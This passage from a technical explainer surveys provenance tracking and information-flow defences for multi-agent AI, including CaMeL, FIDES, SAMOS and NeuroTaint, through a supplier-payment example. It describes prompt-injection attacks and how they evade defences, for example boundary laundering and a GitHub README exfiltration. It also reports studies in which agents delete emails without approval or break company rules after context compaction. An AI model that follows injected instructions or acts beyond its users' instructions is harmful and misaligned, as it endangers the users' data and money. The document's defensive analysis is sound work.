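The polynomial must also be written in terms of the original sources. If a clerk filled in the contract row from the same email, *c* should be replaced by *e*, giving *e*·*p* + *e*, which becomes zero once the company distrusts the email. The original theory covers queries that select, combine and merge rows, but not ones that subtract, such as "every account except the blocked ones".

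In slides from 2007, Green and colleagues name trust conditions as one purpose of the work. They were building ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between separate databases, where each database could use provenance to decide which updates to accept. This is close to the assistant's problem, except that in ORCHESTRA a database query produced the data.

Cheney and colleagues also distinguish eager systems, which carry provenance along with the result, from lazy ones, which work it out later from the source data, the output and the query. The eager method takes extra time and storage. The assistant can't use the lazy method itself because A2A hides the research agent's steps and inputs. Vendor B would have to send provenance with the summary or work it out on request.

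### The supplier payment in W3C PROV

W3C PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, published in 2013. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes PROV's three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. "Agent" is therefore a broader term in PROV than "AI agent", and it covers vendor C's mail tool.

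Named relations connect the three. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. An activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent, and an entity *wasAttributedTo* one. If the search in the supplier payment returns three emails, the main steps look like this:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Search terms | Three emails as text | Vendor C's mail tool |
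| Write the summary | The assistant's request, the three emails | The summary | Vendor B's research agent |
| Prepare the payment | The employee's instruction, the summary | The payment order | Vendor A's assistant |

The relations point backwards in time, so an investigator can start at the payment order and follow them through the summary to the emails. This leads to all three emails, though perhaps only one contained the account number. Another PROV relation, *wasDerivedFrom*, could link the summary directly to that email, but someone has to know about the connection to record it. PROV also has no built-in signatures, so a company that wants to show the record to others needs separate protection, such as a tamper-evident log.

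### How workflow systems capture lineage

Scientists often run the same chain of programs on large amounts of data, and workflow systems can record the lineage while the programs run. Souza and colleagues built their design on one of these systems, Flowcept. To capture a step, a programmer adds a one-line marker above the function that performs it. Each time the function runs, Flowcept records its inputs and outputs, the machine it ran on and its processor use. Flowcept can also collect events from other workflow software, data streams and storage. A central service converts these records into a single format based on PROV and stores them in a database.

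PROV-AGENT extends the method to AI agents in two ways:

- **Tool calls:** A marker on an MCP tool records each execution as an activity with its inputs and outputs, and links it to the agent. This is straightforward because MCP tools already have defined arguments and return values.
- **Model calls:** A wrapper around the language model records the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. The call becomes an activity that used the prompt and generated the response. If a tool relied on the call, the relation *wasInformedBy* connects them.

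The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the effect of different settings for the next layer, and an analysis program scores them. An agent based on GPT-4o then picks a setting. Its choice also influences the decision for the following layer, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print.

Souza and colleagues showed five ways to query the graph. Users could trace a decision back to the first sensor data, see the scores and stated reasoning behind it, retrieve the prompt and response for a surprising choice, follow a decision's effect on later layers, or look for the origin of an error. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they used a workflow that imitated the process. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and report no figures for overhead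 or for how often the queries found the true cause of an error.

A complete lineage graph may not narrow the search much. Each decision uses the one before it, so in a print with 1,000 layers the last decision has 999 earlier ones in its lineage. The same happens in a long conversation if every answer goes back into the agent's input.

The supplier payment would also need more cooperation than the printer. Vendor C would have to add the marker to its mail tool, vendor B would have to wrap its model, and both would have to send their records to a shared database or agree on another way to connect them. Oak Ridge could arrange this because it ran the whole process.

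### Tracing calls between companies

Run-time tracing needs less cooperation between programs, which only have to pass on a few identifiers. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing, divides a run into spans. Each span records one operation, such as a mail search, with its start and end times and a reference to the operation that called it, and these references link the spans into a tree.

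Another W3C standard, Trace Context, sets the format of the identifiers. In the July 2026 version of MCP, messages carry them in their metadata. The field `traceparent` contains the identifiers of the whole trace and the calling span. `tracestate` holds extra data for particular tracing products, and a related field, `baggage`, can carry other named values. According to Model Context Protocol, several software kits passed on such fields before the specification standardized their names.

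Suppose the assistant, the research agent and the mail tool use the same trace identifier, but each vendor stores its own spans. After a disputed payment, the vendors could match their records and see that the assistant called the research agent, which then searched the mailbox. If the assistant had also looked up the supplier in a register before paying, the combined trace would show both the search and the lookup, but not which one supplied the account number. Wang and colleagues make the same point about logs, which may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

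Signing the call history would make it more reliable but wouldn't solve this problem. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the companies on both sides of a model call sign a record of the handoff, so that customers can check their bills for double charges and missing calls. In tests, the auditing program rejected all 1,600 attack queries, even though their signatures were valid. The signed records are strong evidence of which calls took place and what they should have cost, but they don't show which of the three emails influenced the summary.

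### Support and influence

Wang and colleagues' distinction between what supports an output and what influenced it matters for the supplier payment because each relation needs a different kind of evidence:

| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use and generation | The research agent read the email and wrote the summary | The agent's software logs it |
| Dependence | Without the email, the summary would have given another account | Rerun the agent without the email, or track the flow of information |
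| Support | The email gives good grounds for the account number | A person or a model compares the contents |

More detailed logging can't replace the ability to rerun an agent or careful human labelling. For an agent that auditors must be able to examine later, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping ordinary logs of each step and spending the remaining effort on those two methods. They consider an agent's own citations the weakest evidence, because a model can cite a passage it did not use. The same caution applies to the stated reasoning that PROV-AGENT records.

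Reruns can miss dependence when sources overlap. Suppose the research agent had found the email, the web page and the contract, and followed the rule *e*·*p* + *c*. Removing any one of them would leave the account number unchanged, so someone who tested only single removals would conclude that none of the sources mattered. Testing every combination would reveal the rule, but this takes up to 7 reruns for three sources and 1,023 for ten. Some reruns would need repeating because a model may word its answer differently each time.

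It is also hard to measure how well any system recovers these relations. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to final actions and recovery from errors. Existing benchmarks label single relations, such as whether a source supports a claim. They think researchers need repeatable runs and published labels for the relations, and that adding more tasks of the same kind would not close the gap. They rated the entries themselves, without an independent second coder.

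Even good labels might not yield a single correct graph. People can reasonably disagree about whether an email the agent read but did not need counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting several valid graphs or scoring each link separately, and reporting how much the annotators agreed.

All the lineage models require knowing how each processing step's outputs depend on its inputs. In a database, the query specifies which rows to combine and which cells to copy. A workflow record is coarser, linking everything a step wrote to everything it read. That is enough for a program that turns one sensor file into one score, but when a language model reads three emails and writes two sentences, the record doesn't show which emails each sentence drew on.

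## What is lost when a model summarises or merges its inputs?

Vendor C could sign the text of three emails, and vendor B could pass them on with the signatures intact. But the assistant asked for a summary, and vendor C's signatures don't cover it because its bytes are new. Vendor B must sign the summary instead, and can honestly state only a limited amount about it.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from everything in its context: the system prompt, the request, the three emails and the words already written. Any of these may have affected any word of the summary, and the model's training certainly did. Vendor B's platform assembled the context, so it can sign "our model wrote this after reading these three emails" and include a hash of each email. It has no basis for signing "the account number came from the second email", because its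 software never observed such a step.

The list of inputs sets an upper limit on what could have influenced a summary, since an email that never entered the run can't have affected it. But the list grows with every merge. If four research agents each read five documents and a fifth agent merges their summaries, the result has 20 documents on its input list, even if its only account number came from one line in one of them.

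### Handoffs between agents

Rewriting can also remove remarks about a text's origin, such as "not confirmed yet" or "Alex told me this privately", which serve as informal provenance. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remarks survive when one agent briefs another. They wrote 36 scenarios in seven fields, including scheduling, HR and medical administration. Each scenario's transcript mixed facts the next agent needed with boundary markers: hedges, claims of ownership, limits on the audience and requests for confidentiality.

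A model wrote the handoff, and another model scored each marker and each fact as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0).

| Model writing the handoff | Markers, ordinary handoff | Markers, 40-word limit | Markers, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
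| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The 25-word limit was strict, and the models kept most markers without it. But they kept almost all the facts under the same limit, so they were cutting selectively. An unnamed flagship model did no better, scoring 0.526 for markers and 0.983 for facts. Changing the markers' label from "context" to "instructions" made little difference. Later agents also rarely made up for missing markers. When the researchers left the markers out, only 3 of 40 handoffs added any caution about the protected fact.

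Splitting a job among several agents creates more handoffs. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, used 100 variants of a bank's customer checks. A single agent did the whole job, or a three-stage pipeline did it, or an orchestrator gave parts of it to subagents. In the two divided designs, a component saw only what the others wrote to it. Li and Wang counted the cases in which one component discovered a fact that mattered under the bank's rules but the fact did not survive the handoffs. These are the results where the fact had to cross two boundaries:

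| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The rise from 0% to 85% starts from a figure that is zero by definition, because a single agent has no boundary to cross. The comparison between the two models is more informative and suggests that the loss depends heavily on how well a model writes its reports. The counts are small, and only 8 of 596 runs met all of the benchmark's requirements, so most runs had other problems as well.

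The missing facts caused both missed checks and needless escalations. In one task, the deciding component received no information about a hidden owner and skipped the required screening. In another, the customer's name matched that of a politically exposed person, but the date of birth and nationality did not. That mismatch did not reach the deciding component, and the system escalated a harmless case. The orchestrator design found the relevant facts in 27 of 100 runs, against 16 for the single agent, but then lost them in 22 of those 27.

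### Compaction

A single agent can lose information too. When a long session approaches the model's context limit, the agent's software has the model summarise the session and continues from the summary. This is called compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and instructed it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

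The researchers then placed 15 such side constraints in long histories of chats, tool use and research. The compactors they tested kept 17% of them on average. This figure may exaggerate the problem for normal use, because each chat history joined about 128 unrelated conversations, so a summariser could reasonably drop an instruction from the first one. But no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

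Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often models break a rule after it disappears from their context. Seven models received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

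GLM-5.1's good result came mostly from its summaries. On the five tasks with company-specific rules, it broke the rule in 7% of runs when it wrote the summary itself and in 53% when DeepSeek wrote it, though each figure comes from only 15 runs. This is worrying for systems that combine agents from different vendors, since a careful assistant may still have to act on a research agent's careless summary.

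Newer models also lose rules when they summarise. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models from early 2026 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the summaries omitted 0.51 of the three rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the prompt asked the models to keep constraints. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a missing rule.

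Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries preserved 81% of the users' 269 instructions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requests for features but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task and more often drops rules, which it needs only to continue correctly.

These studies measured rules rather than sources. But an agent can also finish a payment without remembering which email supplied the account number, so compaction probably drops sources for the same reason. Keeping references to sources outside the text that the model rewrites could help, as similar methods did for rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept over 90% of side constraints by extracting them separately and attaching them to the summary. Chen's agents stopped breaking rules when the software put the rules back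 after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens.

### Citations written by the model

The least compute-intensive way to link a summary to its sources is to ask the model for citations. This takes a few extra tokens, but the model generates citations the same way it generates any other text and can get them wrong.

To preserve a claim's provenance, an agent must pass on more than a correct citation. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines a Provenance Preservation Rate, the share of claims whose provenance an agent passes on correctly. A claim counts only if the agent's output is valid JSON with some claim text, repeats the source, evidence and support status the agent received, and lists earlier steps that match the agent's place in the chain.

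An agent could meet all these conditions and still change the claim, for example from "the supplier may change its account" to "the supplier has changed its account", with the same source attached. The framework therefore tests the claim's meaning separately. Let *p*(*A*, *B*) be a model's estimate of the probability that statement *A* implies statement *B*, *C*<sub>0</sub> the original claim, and *C<sub>i</sub>* the claim after stage *i*. If *p*(*C<sub>i</sub>*, *C*<sub>0</sub>) reaches a set threshold but *p*(*C*<sub>0</sub>, *C<sub>i</sub>*) does not, the agent has kept the original claim and added something. If neither reaches it, the claim has drifted or disappeared.

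The preservation rate also covers only one stage at a time. If each of four stages preserves provenance for 90% of claims, the share that keep it through all four could be as low as 60%, if each stage fails on different claims, or as high as 90%, if every stage fails on the same ones.

A correct citation can still name a source that had no effect on the answer. Suppose the research agent takes 4471 from an old note in its memory, then finds the same number in a contract and cites the contract. A source can also affect the answer without supporting it, as when the model reads 4471 in an email and writes 4417. The survey of agent traces by Wang and colleagues calls this an attributable hallucination and treats it as a separate, measurable kind of error.

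### Removing sources

To find out what caused a sentence, vendor B can remove a source and see whether the sentence changes. Suppose the first email gives the account number 4471, the second gives 9920, and the third says only that all bank details from before June are out of date. The summary says 9920. Vendor B gives the model the same request again, leaving out one email at a time, and might get these (invented) results:

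| Emails in the context | Probability that the summary gives 9920 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | |
| Second and third | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| First and third | 0.01 | −0.94 |
| First and second | 0.40 | −0.55 |

The second email supplied the number. The third contains no account number, but it made the model choose 9920 over 4471. A citation for the number would name only the second email, so an investigator who relied on citations could miss the third.

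Removing one source at a time takes one extra run per source, and it misses sources that duplicate each other. ContextCite, a 2024 method from MIT researchers, instead removes many random combinations of passages. It measures how likely the model is to write the original text without them, then fits a linear model to score each passage. This limits the number of runs, but the scores are estimates, and a linear model can misjudge passages that matter only in combination.

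The method also needs the emails and access to the model's probabilities. Vendor B may have both, but the assistant has neither. Even vendor B would usually test only the final step. If the second email had really been missing, the research agent might have searched again and found something else.

A model's attention weights show which positions each layer reads from, but after the first few layers, each position already holds information from many earlier tokens. A high weight on the second email therefore wouldn't prove that the number came from there. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see attention weights anyway.

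### Tracing meaning with NeuroTaint

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to reconstruct what influenced an agent's actions from its logs. Their system, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of everything the agent read, stored and called. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it compares the action's content with the untrusted sources behind it. It checks for similar meaning as well as shared words, so it can detect a paraphrase.

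If the method finds no match, it tests whether the action would still have happened with the source removed or replaced by neutral text. This can catch a source that influenced the agent's decision even if none of its words appear in the result. In one test case, a poisoned search result made the agent send its research to an outside address instead of running code.

The test set has 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. Of the flows NeuroTaint reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of all the real flows. Its score combining these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, which relies on labels and known paths between tools. Cai and colleagues built both NeuroTaint and the test set, so its lead may be smaller on other tests.

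The overhead is modest, at 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and an average of 457 tokens for each query about removing a source. A query that short can hardly replay a long run, so the answer is probably a model's estimate of what would have happened. NeuroTaint also works after the run and needs the complete log, including the model's intermediate reasoning. Vendor B could run it and send the assistant a signed result, but the bank order would have to wait for that result.

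### Quotations that code can check

Verbatim quotation avoids most of this guesswork. The model copies a passage and names its source, and an ordinary program searches the source for that exact passage. The check takes very little computation and gives the same answer every time, but the program needs access to the source.

Chen and colleagues used such a check when they built their signed lists of requirements. With no attacker, Qwen3-8B extracted 149 requirements. The program rejected 3 because their quotations did not appear in the request and 7 because their machine-readable versions were faulty. In 54 of the remaining 139, the model quoted a real sentence but turned a preference into an obligation. Even this small model could copy accurately, but it often misjudged what it had copied. Chen and colleagues call verbatim quotation "necessary but not sufficient".

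A quotation can mislead by leaving out its surroundings, as when an agent quotes "use account 9920" from an email that says "please do not use account 9920". Quotations also add tokens. Runs with the unsigned lists averaged 10,400, compared with 8,500 for an ordinary structured handoff, although part of the increase came from correcting rejected decisions. Shortening a signed list breaks its signature. When an intermediate model compressed the handoffs, receivers rejected only 2.1% of the signed lists, but that model was instructed to keep the lists' format.

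### When an agent remembers

Memory adds a delay between reading a source and using it. Suppose the research agent reads the second email in March and stores the note "Supplier S-118 uses account 9920". In May, another employee asks for the supplier's bank details. The agent answers from the note, and the May log records only that the number came from memory.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested whether the tag "UNVERIFIED" survives summarisation when it is attached to a claim that somebody had authorised an action. Ordinary summaries presented the claim as fact in 10% to 13% of cases. When five models compressed the claim into memory notes, they presented it as fact far more often, from 36% of notes for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small open-weight models, and larger ones may keep the warning more often.

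Hu then asked other models to approve or refuse risky actions. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% when it saw the claim with its warning and 98% without it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 6% to 98.5%. In a later test, however, Qwen2.5-14B refused every risky request that carried the warning tag but also all 16 harmless ones. A receiver that knows only that a claim is unverified can't tell which claims to accept, so it also needs a way to verify them.

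More is lost when agents recall only part of what earlier agents stored. Wang, Goyal and colleagues ran a chain of three handoffs in which each agent saw only the previous handoff. With partial recall, the score for boundary markers fell between the first and third handoffs by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When later agents received everything stored, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

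The obvious precaution is to store a record of the source with the note. NeuroTaint saves its labels when an agent writes to memory and restores them when another session retrieves the note. Vendor B could similarly attach the email's identifier, its date and the hash from vendor C's signed result. But if the company deletes mail after 30 days, nobody in May can produce the text to check it against the hash.

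Maxwell's memory database accepts only signed entries, so an agent has to store the signed tool result instead of its own summary. This keeps the evidence but loses the space savings that make summaries attractive for memory.

### What survives each kind of rewriting

How much provenance a receiver can recover depends on what the model did to its inputs:

| What the model does | What a program can establish afterwards |
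|---|---|
| Quotes a passage | The passage appears in the named source |
| Selects one of several records | Which record it selected, but not why |
| Copies a value into a typed field | Where the value appears, if the software keeps the sources |
| Paraphrases or translates | A likely source, by comparing meanings |
| Combines several sources | The list of inputs and an estimate of each one's influence |
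| Makes a judgement, such as "this email looks genuine" | The list of inputs and an estimate of each one's influence |

Maxwell's software shows how quickly a paraphrase becomes hard to trace. One component compares short sequences of words to detect web pages that copy the same original, so that three copies of one rumour don't count as three sources. It detected all the copies when about 15% of the text had changed, but only 40% of the groups of copies at about 30%, and none at about 45%. Methods that compare meaning, like NeuroTaint's, can trace heavier paraphrasing, but they may also link honest emails from different people that happen to mean the same thing.

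Typed fields work better if the software records a source for each value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does this for every argument of a tool call. In the supplier payment, it could record that the amount came from the employee and the account number from the mail search. The system treats a source identifier that matches no recorded step as unknown and hostile. It also records each value's depth, which is the number of untrusted retrievals in a row that led to it. A number copied from an email would have a depth of one, and a number copied from a page linked in that email would have a depth of two.

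A typed field is only as reliable as its contents. One *Facts Without Rules* test gave each fact a field listing who was allowed to see it. When the researchers filled in this field from their own correct answers, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 tries each. When the researchers made 30% of the labels wrong, the models leaked 11 and 15 times, respectively.

Vendor B could use these differences by having its research agent's model return only the identifier of the email it selects as best. Ordinary code would then copy the account number from vendor C's signed result and forward both. The number would have the same exact where-provenance as a value that a database query copies from a cell. The assistant could check that the number appears in an email that vendor C returned, without trusting vendor B's model to copy it. But it couldn't check why the model chose that email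 over the other two, and the third email would still influence that choice.

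## Can content carry labels of origin and trust across hops?

Vendor B's software can list the emails its model read, though it can't establish which one produced the account number in the model's summary. Information-flow control needs only that list. Every item carries a label, and anything derived from several items gets a label at least as restrictive as each of their labels. A program checks the label before the agent acts.

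### Denning's lattice

Dorothy Denning, an American computer scientist, published the model in 1976 for conventional programs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, restate it for AI agents. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label is either public or secret. In both pairs, the second label is the more restrictive. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, its label is

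*ℓ<sub>z</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>x</sub>* ⊔ *ℓ<sub>y</sub>*

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and combining public and secret data gives secret data. A set of labels in which every pair has a join is, roughly, a lattice.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read an item. The join then keeps only the people who appear on every list. Suppose vendor B's model writes its summary from the employee's request, a supplier's email and a contract in the company's archive:

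| Item | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Employee, finance manager |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Employee, finance manager, supplier |
| Contract | Trusted | Employee, company lawyer |
| Summary of all three | Untrusted | Employee |

Kolluri and colleagues describe two rules that use such labels. Under the trusted-action rule, an agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to take it and the arguments that matter come from trusted data. Under the permitted-flow rule, an agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

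The trusted-action rule blocks the supplier payment even if the account number is correct, because the label records only that an outsider could have influenced the number. The permitted-flow rule stops the assistant from sending the summary to the finance manager for the second approval, because she may not read the contract. Both results follow correctly from the labels, but the company would find them frustrating.

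### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. If a single agent handled the whole supplier payment, it would take these steps:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program: search the mailbox, extract the account number, pay the invoice.
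2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the account number.
4. The interpreter records that the number derives from the emails.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the company's policy against the labels of the arguments.

A hidden line telling the agent to forward the mailbox has no effect because the program has no forwarding step. If a hidden line makes the second model return the fraudster's account number, however, the attack still works unless the policy in step 5 blocks account numbers that come from email. CaMeL's fixed plan therefore protects the choice of actions, but the company has to write policies to protect the data those actions use.

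Peters-Gill and colleagues tested several CaMeL agents working together. An orchestrator requested information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and instructed a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as instructions from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

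They call this boundary laundering. It could happen in the supplier payment if the name field on an invoice contained an instruction and the assistant copied it into its request to the research agent. They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool is vulnerable to it if users can make requests that pass one tool's output to another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the message. The sender's interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and labels travel with the variables. The table gives the share of successful attacks in 949 attempts per model and setting:

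| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and one of the researchers helped design CaMeL, so an independent test with attackers who adapt to the defence would be more convincing.

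Agents complete considerably fewer tasks with these defenses. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacker, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent could not find the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar one, and the program above it continued with the wrong data. A research agent that returned the bank details of the supplier's sister company could cause the same error.

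These tests ran without data policies, which would probably block more tasks. CaMeL's interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies. If an untrusted value determines whether the program changes a variable, a variable left unchanged may keep its trusted label even though its final value depends on untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL is also limited between vendors because vendor B can't see whether vendor A's interpreter kept tool outputs out of the message. Vendor B would have to rely on vendor A's word.

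### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent change its plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put the label tracking in the planner, the software that decides when to query the model and when to call a tool. The planner keeps a label for the model's whole context. For the supplier payment, it would work like this:

1. The context starts as trusted, since it contains only the employee's request and the system's instructions.
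2. The mail tool returns three emails with a label on each field. The planner hides every field that would taint the context and shows the model a variable name instead.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model without tools extract something from it.
4. If the model must read the contents itself, it can open the variable. The context then becomes untrusted.
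5. Before each tool call, the planner checks the labels of the context and the arguments against the policy.

Labeling each argument separately allows finer rules than one label for everything. For example, a policy could require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow its text to be untrusted.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Prompt injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, because the model could still open variables and follow instructions it found there. None succeeded with the checks on.

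Part of this result follows from the set-up, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. Nobody labelling a real mailbox can know in advance which fields attacks will use. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so an observer may still infer secret information from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

Kolluri and colleagues, who overlap with the FIDES team, argue that the usual measure of lost utility is unfair. It compares an agent that must work without any human approval with an unprotected agent that nobody restricts, although companies normally make an unprotected agent ask before it does anything consequential. They counted the approvals instead. These are the AgentDojo results for OpenAI's o3-mini:

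| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Tracks labels, hides nothing | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the model the policies, so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). These counts are based on the assumption that people approve the right things, which may be more likely when they get fewer requests.

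### SAMOS

CaMeL and FIDES both require changes inside the agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, moves the check to a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. Its system, SAMOS, labels tools instead of data. Each tool has a high or low label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for where it writes. The tool's developer or the company's administrator sets these labels, and the gateway keeps a running label for the session.

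The one case study of SAMOS is a published attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository. One issue contains instructions to read the user's other repositories and add what the agent finds to the public README. When the agent calls the tool that reads a private repository, SAMOS detects that the session has already read public content and blocks the call.

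Under Denning's model, the agent could have read the private file. Doing so would have raised the session's label, and the gateway would have blocked the later write to the public README. Blocking the read stops the attack earlier, but it would also stop an honest developer whose task needs both a public issue and a private file.

Because each label applies to a whole tool, SAMOS can't distinguish two repositories that the agent reads with the same tool. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report the confidentiality of each result, or that developers could split the tool into public and private versions. SAMOS also has no integrity labels. It might prevent the research agent from publishing the company's mail, but it would treat a fraudster's email and a genuine contract in the same mailbox alike. The July 2026 version of MCP removed protocol-level sessions, so the gateway would need another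 way to tell which calls belong together.

The thesis reports no benchmark, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks SAMOS would block. But a company could install the gateway without access to the agent's planner.

### Why labels accumulate

Joins only ever make labels more restrictive. If 5% of sources are untrusted and a result draws on 20 independent sources, the probability that it becomes tainted is

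1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>20</sup> = 1 − 0.358 ≈ 64%

| Sources behind the result | Tainted if 5% are untrusted | Tainted if 1% are untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Dividing the work among agents doesn't help if someone merges the results. If four agents each read five sources, each report has a 23% chance of being tainted, but a summary of all four is again tainted 64% of the time. To lower that rate to 10%, the company would have to cut the share of untrusted sources from 5% to about 0.5%. The true rate would be lower if untrusted sources tend to occur together, for example because they come from the same website.

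In the FIDES experiments, tracking labels and enforcing the policies cut a basic GPT-4o agent's success rate on harmless tasks from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in chat, because the first untrusted result tainted everything after it. FIDES reached 52.5% in banking and 47.6% in chat under the same rules by hiding data in variables. The remaining loss is still large, and some of it is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

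Another way to slow the accumulation is to estimate which inputs influenced an answer, similar to the ablation methods, and then regenerate the answer from those inputs alone. The new answer needs only their labels because the model received no other inputs when generating it.

### Who may remove a label?

Without a way to relabel data, the assistant could never pay into an account it learned about by email. Endorsement raises the integrity of data from untrusted to trusted, and declassification lowers its confidentiality.

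In Prudentia, the user can endorse the contents of a variable when the agent opens it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user must approve each of the ten actions, whereas endorsing the email takes one decision. The model can choose when to request endorsement, but it can't change a label itself.

But if the employee endorses the supplier's email because the account number looks right, she also makes everything else in it trusted, including a line in white type that she can't see. For the payment, she should endorse only the account number, after confirming it by calling the supplier on a known phone number.

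The policy's author can also allow some relabelling in advance. FIDES can restrict the extracting model to a fixed type of answer and add that type to the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among four accounts in the company's register carries two bits, so neither has room for an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy could accept such answers in consequential actions even when they come from untrusted text. They left this feature out of their benchmark runs.

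Even a one-bit answer can do harm. If the question is "Has the finance manager approved this payment?", a fraudster only needs to turn a no into a yes. Choosing among registered accounts is safer, because even a manipulated answer sends the money to an account the company has already checked.

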